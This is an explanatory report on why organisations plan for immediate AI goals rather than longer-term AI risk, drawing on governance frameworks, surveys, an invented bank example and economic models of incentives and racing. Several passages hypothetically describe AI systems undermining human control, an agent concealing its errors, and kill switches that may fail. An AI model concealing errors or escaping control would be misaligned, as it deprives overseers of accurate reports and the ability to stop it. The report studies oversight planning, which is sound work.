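# Why organisations focus on immediate AI goals instead of longer-term AI risk

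## What would it mean for an organisation to plan for longer-term AI risk?

Most organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) put their money, staff and attention into results they can reach within a few quarters, and plan little for harm that may come later. Three explanations are common. Rewards may favour near-term results, the organisation may lack people who could do the planning, or the staff who understand the technology may fail to get through to its leaders.

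Immediate AI goals are the results an organisation expects from AI within about a year, such as a product launch, lower costs or higher revenue. *Toward AI Governance* (Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues, 2022) reports aims of this kind from interviews with 15 people at three Norwegian energy companies. AI helped the companies most by cutting maintenance costs, making development more flexible, raising confidence in their results and giving them an edge over competitors.

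Longer-term AI risk is harm that may arise years ahead, or from systems more capable than today's. The most discussed form is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. Longer-term risk also includes slower, more ordinary harms, such as a water utility coming to depend on AI so heavily that its engineers can no longer run the network themselves.

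Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition sets no time limit, so it includes distant harms. An organisation can manage present harms well, such as biased decisions or leaked data, and still have no plan for later ones.

### Developers and deployers

Developers train AI models, while deployers use models that others have made, in their own work or products. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Banks, hospitals and ministries are mostly deployers. The legal categories differ slightly. Under the EU AI Act, a bank that commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name can count as a "provider" as well as a deployer.

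Developers and deployers can address the risk in different ways. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. Developers shape capability and propensity through training and testing. Deployers have little influence over either, but they decide much about the environment, including how critical the work is, what the system can access, and which permissions it has, such as running code or starting a payment. For example, a hospital that rents a model cannot retrain it, but can decide never to give it permission to change a prescription.

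Platform providers, tool providers and app developers may stand between the model developer and the deployer, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The deployer stays accountable for what its systems do, but it may struggle to find out what a supplier's system stores or infers.

### Who decides, and what each can see

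An organisation's AI governance consists of the roles, rules and checks by which it decides how to build and use AI. A decision usually passes through several people, who each see a different part of the problem.

Engineers, researchers and security specialists make up the technical staff. Engineers choose how to connect a model to other software, which tests to run and how to respond to an odd result. They see the logs, the failed tests and the workarounds added just before a release, but are less likely to see the company's finances or what it has promised investors. Their manager decides which features to build, who works on them and when to release them, and mostly sees schedules, costs and customer demand.

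The security chief, usually titled chief information security officer (CISO), sets the minimum protections for every system and has specialists attack those systems to find weaknesses. This gives the CISO a view across products that a single manager lacks, but only of intrusions and leaks. Whether next year's model will behave differently from this year's is not obviously a security question, and it can easily become no one's responsibility.

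Executives divide the budget and decide what to do when a safety concern conflicts with a release date. They work largely from summaries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that staff at every level have reasons to pass good news upward, so executives may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk.

The board of directors oversees the executives, approves strategy and decides how much risk to accept. Directors depend heavily on the information executives give them. Yet Campos and colleagues describe the board as the body specifically responsible for considering the longer term, so the people with that responsibility have the least direct access to test results.

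A chief risk officer reports to the board on how much risk the company is running. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes how a chief audit executive who is independent of senior management can tell the directors how far to trust those reports. Most big technology companies have an audit team, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), but these teams often neglect the risks that AI poses to society.

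### What planning consists of

An organisation can plan for longer-term AI risk without forecasting what AI will do in 2031 or acting on every worry. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, compare the problem to a strategy meeting at a chemical company. One executive raises the danger of spills, and another warns that the whole carbon-intensive business may have no future. Executives trained in risk management would see merit in both concerns and prepare for both. The four standard responses to any risk are to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A company may therefore examine the risk of losing control of AI and decide to tolerate it for now. This differs from neglect because the company has considered the risk and can reconsider it when the facts change.

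In practice a plan has six parts:

- A named owner, meaning one senior manager who answers for the risk. Handing work to software does not alter this: in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a named person and the governing body remain responsible for what they allow an AI system to do.
- A budget. Campos and colleagues recommend a register of risks in which every entry has an action plan with dates, duties and resources.
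- Staff who have time for the work and no release date of their own to meet. The same framework separates the officer who advises on risk from the managers who take the decisions, since deadlines and performance targets otherwise tend to win.
- Scenarios that go beyond the current product. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, argues that firms should plan for a wide range of outcomes even though nobody knows the timing.
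- Conditions for stopping. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example: if a model scores 60% on a particular set of hacking tests, the developer must have reached a stated level of security. If it has not, development goes on hold until it does. Frontier developers publish commitments of this general type in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.
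- A tested way to shut the system down. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The only way to know is to try the switch on the real system, with its real connections, before an emergency.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as release approaches.

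### A bank that gives agents access to accounts

Banks already use AI agents on a large scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees of the American bank BNY are building agents, and that agents at the Singaporean bank DBS draft credit assessments for about 1,500 staff.

In an invented example, a retail bank wants to let an agent work inside customers' accounts. The agent explains spending, reviews bills and prepares payments, and the customer approves each payment. *AI-GRACE* (2026) works through a similar service, whose owner wants tasks done correctly, with less effort for the client and at a total cost the bank can sustain. The invented bank has similar goals for this year. To plan for longer-term risk, it would also have to ask questions about more capable agents in three to five years.

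| Goal for this year | Question for three to five years ahead |
|---|---|
| Launch to 200,000 customers by September | Which actions will the bank never hand to an agent, however well it performs? |
| Cut calls to the contact centre by 15% | If the agents stop for a week, who does the work, and does anyone still know how? |
| Keep wrong payments below one in 10,000 | How would the bank notice an agent that concealed an error? |
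| Have staff check 2% of payments | Who checks when the volume is a hundred times larger? |
| Stay within the price agreed with the model's developer | What if the next model behaves differently, or if rival banks' agents run on the same model and all move money at once? |

On the question of checking, a sound arrangement can fail through growth alone. Suppose each of the 200,000 customers makes five payments a month through the agent, and staff check 2% of those million payments. At three minutes each, the 20,000 checks take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time employees. Four years later, two million customers have agents that each take 50 actions a month. Checking 2% then means two million checks and 100,000 hours a month, the work of nearly 670 people. The bank would have to hire them, check less, or design another control. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the cost of oversight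 can undermine the reason for having an agent.

An organisation could instead send only the consequential actions to a person. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a threshold above which a customer-facing agent may not act alone. The agent's confidence would be a poor substitute, because an agent can confidently misread an ambiguous request as permission to make a payment. But someone has to set the threshold and revise it as the agents take on more.

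They are likely to take on more. Mills cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which measured how long a software task frontier models can complete on their own about half the time. Judged by how long the task takes a person, that length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The figures are only a rough guide to what the bank's agent will manage, because they cover software tasks rather than banking.

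Hsu and colleagues sort agents into tiers by how much they do and who takes over when they cannot continue. This year's agent belongs in a middle tier, where a person approves every material action and always takes over if the agent cannot continue. In the top tier, nobody approves actions beforehand. Software blocks any action outside set limits, and a system that cannot continue must bring itself to a tested safe state. Even if the bank never chooses to move its agent up a tier, a model update or a new tool can change what the agent can do without an explicit decision by the bank.

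Few of the questions in the right-hand column need a full answer this year, but the bank needs to start work on some of them. It can negotiate now for notice of model changes, or keep enough trained staff to run the service by hand. Regulators allow for such lead times. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. Its requirements on oversight apply after one year and those on life-cycle controls and capability after two, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. American banks have less direction because the April 2026 federal guidance on model risk management does not cover agents, as Hsu and colleagues note.

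### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose the bank meets every goal in the left-hand column and never starts on those in the right-hand column. Incentives, skills and communication would each explain this, but we would expect different things to change it depending on which explanation is right.

If organisations focus on immediate AI goals because they lack the skills to assess longer-term risk, hiring should help them plan further ahead. A bank that hired a few people who can work out how more capable agents might fail should start to answer questions about longer-term risk, even if it left bonuses unchanged.

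If poor communication is the cause, we would expect informed boards to plan further ahead. The bank's engineers may already know that the checks will not scale. The directors would probably provide money and staff once they heard this in terms they could use.

If incentives are the cause, firms with informed boards and capable staff should still favour the near term. An AI launch may bring a bank returns this year, while any harm may fall to a later chief executive, or on customers and other banks. Economists call harm to people outside the organisation that causes it an externality. Frontier developers can help test this prediction because they employ specialists in these risks and some of their leaders have publicly warned of the danger.

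Comparing firms will not easily show whether hiring risk specialists or briefing the board leads a company to plan further ahead. A company that already worries about the distant future is more likely to do both, so long horizons and well-staffed risk teams would occur together even if the hiring had no effect. Studying the same firm before and after such a change would give better evidence.

The causes can also combine. A firm that is rewarded for this year's launch may not pay for specialists, and to outsiders it then looks like a firm that cannot find them. Staff who expect trouble for reporting bad news will soften their reports, so incentives can also keep a board ignorant. At the invented bank, a newly hired specialist might warn that the checks will not keep up, and the product manager might cut the warning from the board's papers to protect the September launch. Hiring the specialist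 would then seem to have changed nothing, even though the bank had lacked someone who could see the problem.

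## How far ahead do organisations plan for AI risk?

There appears to be no large survey of what deployers plan to do about AI risk five or more years from now, or of how they would handle systems far more capable than today's. Researchers and consultancies have instead asked organisations what controls they have now and what dangers their leaders expect. The answers suggest that most organisations plan only a short way ahead, but this evidence is indirect.

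Surveys of current AI controls are better evidence that long-term plans are missing than that good ones exist. A bank that does not know how to switch off the AI agent it uses now is unlikely to have a tested way to switch off a more capable one. But even if a bank can stop its current agent within minutes, it may not have considered the risks AI could pose in 2030.

### Stopping a system and explaining a failure

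ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Results were similar among the 681 European respondents, of whom 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system and 42% were confident of explaining an incident.

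In ISACA's full results, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. This is a bad sign, because people in their jobs would often help to write or check such a process. A failed test would be stronger evidence, since a privacy officer may be unaware of a shutdown switch that the engineers test every month.

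A 60-minute shutdown also becomes less adequate as use grows. Customers of the hypothetical bank make a million payments a month through its agent, or about 1,400 an hour. At the volume imagined for four years later, the agent would take about 137,000 actions an hour.

Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from an accounting and advisory firm, covers 950 senior leaders at American businesses. Only 20% had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure, while nearly three in four were piloting, scaling or running agents with access to their data and processes. Just 5% let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review. Restricting agents in this way lowers the risk for as long as the restriction lasts.

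The survey's best-known figure is that 78% of respondents lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The audit was hypothetical, and the 78% includes everyone who did not answer "very confident", even those who thought they would probably pass. Only 7% of companies still piloting AI were very confident, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it, so the 78% figure would have been much lower if more of the companies surveyed had fully integrated AI.

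An auditor who arrived within 90 days would mostly examine current systems, such as how they reach decisions and who is accountable for them, so passing the audit would not show that an organisation plans far ahead either.

Three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but only 52% had set clear expectations for AI governance, according to Grant Thornton's *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging* (2026). At least a fifth of boards had therefore approved such investments without setting clear expectations for governance.

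### Who has the authority to say no

A condition for stopping has little effect unless someone can enforce it. For *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, Frimpong and Botchey (2026) surveyed senior staff at 351 organisations, 73% of which already used AI. They asked about formal roles, such as chief AI officer, responsible AI lead, algorithmic auditor and governance committee, and about the power and resources of the most senior role.

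Of the 285 organisations that answered the question about authority, 58 (20%) said the role could approve or veto AI systems. Another 113 said it was advisory but influential, and 95 (a third) said it was either limited to documentation and compliance or purely symbolic. The other 19 were not sure.

Resources were just as uneven. Of 284 organisations, 65 had a dedicated team of at least five people and 69 had a team of two to four. Another 80 either shared the work among other teams or had no dedicated resources. More than a quarter of respondents could not say who the role reported to, although Frimpong and Botchey had sought people who knew their organisation's governance structures.

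These proportions are rough. The paper's breakdown of organisations by type implies that about 137 of the 351 had no formal role and about 214 had one. Yet 285 respondents rated the role's authority, so some may have described an informal role or one missing from the list.

The sample probably overrepresents organisations interested in AI governance, so the true share with an AI governance role may be lower. Frimpong and Botchey found many of their candidates by searching websites and job advertisements for phrases such as "responsible AI lead", then encouraged recipients to forward the questionnaire.

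The study also does not show whether anyone in these roles thinks about future AI systems. The only future date in the questionnaire is 18 months away, and it concerns organisations that plan to adopt AI.

### When leaders expect the harm

Leaders expect serious harm from AI, but mostly later. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, leaders and experts scored the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

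The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low in the short term because respondents see the harm as distant, or because they counted it under other risks, such as misinformation, which ranked second over two years. If they counted it elsewhere, they worry about AI now more than the ranking suggests. The category is also broad, covering any negative consequence of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so a high score need not reflect a fear of losing control of AI.

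AI ranked much higher in the short term on another question in the same survey, which asked respondents to choose the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, with 4% of respondents choosing it. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank in this kind of vote while barely changing its average score.

Only 38% of the 1,302 respondents came from business. The survey covered dangers to the world rather than to respondents' own organisations, and it took place in August and September 2025, before the advances of 2026. The World Economic Forum separately asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own countries, and those in Germany and Kuwait ranked AI as the top threat. That survey was limited to the next two years, so these leaders' short-term and long-term views cannot be compared.

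NC State and Protiviti's *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies fear for themselves. Among 1,540 directors and executives, AI ranked sixth of 28 risks over the next two to three years. Looking ten years ahead, 39% named AI deployments as a top challenge, behind customers and competition (42%) and security and privacy (40%). But NC State and Protiviti also write that the biggest risk organisations face today "is doing nothing", so an executive who worries about AI deployments may mainly fear falling behind competitors.

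Planning for 2036 also takes more of leaders' time than being concerned about it. PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026) covered 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. They said they spent 47% of their time on issues less than a year away and 16% on those more than five years away. The question was about their work in general, so that 16%, less than one day in a five-day week, has to cover AI risk and every other long-range subject.

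Companies can be patient when waiting for returns on AI. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), 94% of 2,360 respondents said their organisation would keep investing in AI even if it did not produce the desired financial results within 12 months. This suggests that companies look beyond the next quarter in at least some decisions about AI, although a year is not a long horizon.

### Preparing for far more capable AI

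*Confronting Impossible Futures*, an undated essay from One Useful Thing, argues that very few organisations seriously allow for continued AI improvement in their strategic plans, even though those plans often cover a decade or more. Nobody knows how AI will develop, but organisations already plan for recessions and natural disasters they cannot predict. The claim about strategic plans is one writer's observation, and existing surveys can neither confirm nor refute it.

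| Survey | Who answered | Subject and time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Over 3,400 audit, security and governance professionals | Controls and policies now |
| Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders at American businesses | Controls now, and a hypothetical audit within 90 days |
| Frimpong and Botchey | Senior staff at 351 organisations | Governance roles now |
| BCG | 2,360 respondents | Investment if returns disappoint over 12 months |
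| PwC | 4,454 chief executives | Time spent on all issues, from under one year to over five |
| NC State and Protiviti | 1,540 directors and executives | Concerns over two to three years and over ten |
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 leaders and experts | Severity of global risks over two years and over ten |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers in six areas, including existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could threaten human survival. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F. Seven of the nine did better on current harms than on existential safety, while xAI and Mistral got an F in both.

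Seven outside reviewers set the grades, largely from public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A developer with a good but private plan could therefore score badly, especially if it ignored the Institute's questionnaire, as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did. Secrecy probably doesn't explain every failing grade, because Meta and Z.ai completed the questionnaire and still got an F.

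The Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (November 2025) found no explicit strategy from OpenAI for controlling artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental tasks. It also found no public quantitative safety plan from Anthropic, though it noted the company's safety research and internal oversight. The Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and may set a higher standard for existential safety than for current harms, but these specific findings are easier to check than its broader judgements.

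### How far to trust the surveys

ISACA and Grant Thornton both sell help with the problems their surveys describe. ISACA offers AI courses and three new AI credentials, and Grant Thornton sells advisory services. The survey answers may still be accurate, but both organisations have a reason to lead with the worrying ones. Grant Thornton could instead have led with the finding that 95% of organisations do not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review.

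The choice of respondents also affects the figures. ISACA surveyed individuals, so its figures for "organisations" are shares of respondents, and a large employer may be counted many times. Grant Thornton surveyed 390 leaders in operations, 313 in finance and 234 in IT, but only 13 chief executives or managing partners. Many of those describing what boards had done may never have attended a board meeting. It also recruited 100 people from most industries, regardless of each industry's size, so its totals do not represent American business as a whole.

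People can also misjudge their own organisations. Frimpong and Botchey asked respondents to rate the maturity of their AI governance from 1 to 5. A group of 72 organisations with no formal roles averaged 2.94, while a group of 113, nearly all of which had such roles, averaged 2.57. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers used these ratings to sort the organisations into groups. People who have never looked closely at their governance may also have found fewer faults in it.

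Even when an organisation has an AI policy, its staff may not follow it. In the ISACA poll, 38% of respondents said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. The poll also covered enforcement of one specific rule, disclosing the use of AI in work products. Some 18% said their organisation required disclosure and enforced the rule, while 20% said it required disclosure but did not enforce the rule consistently.

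A policy on stopping AI systems may be harder to enforce than one on labelling documents, because halting a profitable product could cost a great deal and labelling costs almost nothing. Researchers could learn more about such a policy by asking for facts that outsiders can verify, such as the date of the last shutdown test, the name of the manager responsible for longer-term risk, and the last release delayed by a safety concern.

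## Which incentives favour immediate goals?

Protecting against a distant AI failure costs money this year, while any benefit comes later and much of it may go to people outside the organisation. A firm can therefore reject a safeguard that would benefit society more than it costs, even when its executives understand the danger and calculate the firm's own costs and benefits correctly.

### A safeguard against a loss in year eight

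In an invented example, an AI company can buy a safeguard for $20 million. Without it, the company's system has a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion loss in year 8. The safeguard lowers that chance to 1%, so it prevents an average loss of $50 million (1% of $5 billion).

A sum due in eight years is worth less than the same sum today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. Economists account for this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, they divide the future sum by 1.03 eight times, so $50 million of protection in eight years is worth $39.5 million today. Society should therefore buy that protection at its price of $20 million.

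The company, by contrast, discounts at 12% because its investors expect that return each year. It also has only $1 billion to lose, because beyond that it is bankrupt and other people bear the damage. One per cent of $1 billion is $10 million, which is worth about $4 million today, so spending $20 million to avoid that loss would be bad business.

The manager who has to approve the safeguard expects to leave in year 4. Its $20 million cost would reduce the profits on which the manager's bonus depends, while any loss it might prevent would come under a successor.

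| Who decides | Loss they count | Discount rate | Value of the safeguard today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 billion | 3% | $39.5 million |
| A company that would pay for all the damage | $5 billion | 12% | $20.2 million |
| A company with $1 billion to lose, but as patient as society | $1 billion | 3% | $7.9 million |
| The company in the example | $1 billion | 12% | $4.0 million |
| A manager who leaves in year 4 | None | Any | Nothing |

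Discounting at 12% alone would leave the company roughly indifferent to the safeguard, which would cost $20 million and provide protection worth $20.2 million. The limit on what the company can lose reduces the safeguard's value more. If the loss were due in year 20, however, discounting at 12% would alone cut that value to $5.2 million, slightly below the $5.5 million that would remain with the limited loss and a 3% rate.

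Everyone in the example also knows the probabilities, but nobody knows them for an AI disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an analysis of what distorts safety decisions at frontier developers, Trout (2025) says people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to give them far too much weight. Older firms handle such risks better in industries that have already had a catastrophe. Trout favours making some AI insurance compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout and sells AI insurance, did not fund the research but could profit from the recommendation.

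### Losses that other people bear

A company may escape part of the cost of an accident because nobody can make it pay. This is the simplest form of the externality. If the agents of several banks run on the same model and all move money at once, a small bank that uses no AI could fail as a result. Its depositors would struggle to show which bank or developer had caused the failure. Trout expects developers to avoid liability for many harms that arise when numerous AI agents interact, because causation is so hard to establish.

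In other cases a court can identify the firm responsible and order full compensation, but the firm does not have the money. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. A company with $1 billion pays $1 billion whether the damage is $1.5 billion or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability.

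Trout imagines a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, to see which AI companies might be in this position. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay, with net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, since investors might supply more money after a disaster or might rush to withdraw. These judgements are now out of date because they use company finances from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion.

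Trout had argued in earlier work that the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, and was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter at least as much. One reason is that Trout thinks the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if the law required the companies to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is an intuition about two people, not evidence, but it fits with how the richest developers compete as hard as the others.

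The simple account leaves out that bankruptcy also costs the owners the firm's future profits. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout uses, find that the effect depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the firm. If the main threat is a ruinous lawsuit, safety spending protects those profits, and the firm may take more care than a company that could pay any damages in full. If the main threat is running out of money, each dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer, so the firm takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict.

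Many AI start-ups seem closer to the second situation. They run at large losses and rely on investors who expect fast growth, so falling behind a rival looks like a more immediate danger than a rare accident. Trout cites some evidence from other industries, where studies found that firms with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. However, a shortage of cash could produce the same pattern even if firms never weighed these dangers against each other.

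An expected government rescue can have a similar effect to bankruptcy because it also limits the owners' losses. The more governments treat AI as essential to the economy and national security, the more plausible a rescue becomes. But a disaster could bring harsh regulation instead, and a company that expects a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

### Safety research that rivals can use

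Sometimes a company has to develop a safeguard because it cannot buy one. Suppose the $20 million pays for research, and the results soon reach four rivals through publications and departing staff. Each of the five companies faces the same risk as the one in the example, so each gains $4.04 million of protection. Their combined gain is $20.2 million, slightly more than the research costs, so a joint project would be worth funding. But no company would spend $20 million alone to gain $4.04 million, and each would do best if a rival paid for the research.

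Crowded markets make this worse. Research costs the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million, so a company with many rivals has fewer sales from which to recover the cost.

Trout argues that much AI safety research has both features. It consists mainly of ideas, which spread more easily than machinery, and some of it is basic science that needs money long before it yields anything useful. The argument is weaker for work that also improves the product. Developers have put great effort into training models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models better behaved and more pleasant to use. Developers have less commercial reason to study how to control a highly capable model that might be working against them.

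Frontier developers do publish some research of that second type, so they must benefit from it. It may help them recruit scientists who care about the subject, or give them a voice when governments write rules. The theory predicts that developers will do too little exploratory research, but they could still do a fair amount.

### Competition for market share

Safeguards can also take time. If a company delays a launch for three months of testing, some customers will build their software around a rival's model and may not come back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how this competitive pressure can lead companies to deploy AI unsafely, even though this is in nobody's interest.

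*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

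A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

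- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival, instead of losing to one, is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The team loses *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

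With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, safety settles at one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. These cuts give no team an advantage, because all teams cut safety by the same amount. Each still wins with probability 1/*n*, as it would if all had chosen complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a maximum capability of 2:

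| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. A larger role for capability does too, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger. Knowledge of capability is harmful because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the team in second place, so its safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster. This result applies only to knowledge of teams' capabilities, so it is not a reason to keep safety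 tests secret.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one prize, safety always slows a team down, and the only outcomes are success and disaster. There are no customers, courts or regulators. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, including unequal enmity between teams, vague information about capability and a race that unfolds over time. In practice, several frontier developers sell models at once, and a company in second place can take the lead within months. That should make taking extreme risks to win less attractive than it is in the model.

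Developers' beliefs about the prize may matter more than its true size. Trout points out that the heads of the leading companies describe the pursuit of human-level AI as a contest with the future of humanity at stake. Investors also expect an enormous market. In 2025 they valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. People who think the winner will take everything will act somewhat like the teams in the model, even if second place turns out to be quite profitable.

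Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is weaker than the theory. It includes press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. The survey doesn't measure how much companies spend on safety.

### Managers who leave, and work that nobody measures

Trout quotes the scholar John Downer on why organisations deal poorly with rare disasters. Managers hold their posts for only a few years, and company strategy has to satisfy investors every quarter, so it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Even without the invented safeguard, for example, there is a 98% chance that nothing happens in year 8. Refusing to buy it will therefore almost certainly look prudent, and a manager who does buy it will probably never be able to show that it achieved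 anything.

Shares could in principle give a departing manager a stake in what happens in year 8. If investors could see the safeguard and value it correctly, it would add about $6.4 million to the company's value in year 4. A manager with 0.1% of the shares would gain $6,400 from that increase but would already have borne $20,000 of the original cost. Pay that depended on results after year 8 would give the manager a reason to consider those results, but the manager would still count only the company's own $1 billion.

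Bonuses create another problem when a job has several parts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employee whose employer can measure some tasks and not others. A bonus for a measured task makes time spent on it more rewarding and discourages the employee from using that time for anything else, because doing so means giving up the bonus.

The invented bank that is giving AI agents access to customers' accounts can easily measure whether the service launches by September and whether calls fall by 15%, but not how well its product manager has thought about an agent that conceals errors. On a fixed salary, the manager might willingly spend five hours a week on that problem if asked. But if each hour of progress towards the launch earns a $100 bonus, those five hours cost the manager $500 a week, and a bigger bonus would raise that cost.

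An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even when it has good, objective measures of output and its staff respond strongly to incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can account for such wages, which are hard to explain with simpler theories of pay. The effect requires that the tasks compete for the same time and attention. If the work that gets the agent ready for September also makes its errors easier to find, a launch bonus could help with both.

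A safety bonus would not necessarily solve the problem. The bank would have to base the bonus on something it can count, such as the number of tests completed, which would give staff a reason to run many easy tests and avoid the slow, awkward ones.

Organisations can drift towards quick results even when no bonus rewards them. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March distinguishes between exploitation, in which an organisation refines what it already does, and exploration, in which it searches for something new. The returns from exploitation are faster, more certain and easier to trace to the people responsible, so an organisation that learns from results will do more of it. As the organisation gets better at its existing work, the alternatives look worse by comparison.

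March was writing about organisational learning in general, but the argument extends easily to AI. A team that uses an agent to shorten customer calls knows within weeks whether it has succeeded, while a colleague who studies how the bank would cope with far more capable agents may have little to show after two years. The colleague's work can lose its budget without anyone deciding against it, because the calls team has better results to present each time managers divide the money.

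### What finance chiefs and directors report

The clearest evidence that companies give up future value for present results comes from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They surveyed finance executives at 401 firms and interviewed 20 more. When asked how much value their firm would sacrifice to avoid uneven earnings, 52% said a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. Only 22% said none.

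Some 80% of the executives also said that if the company were about to miss its quarterly earnings target, it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Preparation for longer-term AI risk would often be funded from budgets like these, since it consists largely of research, testing and spare staff whose absence nobody notices for a while.

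In another question, respondents considered a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. If the company could take it on and still meet analysts' earnings forecast, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the same project would push earnings ten cents a share below the forecast, the average fell to 59%.

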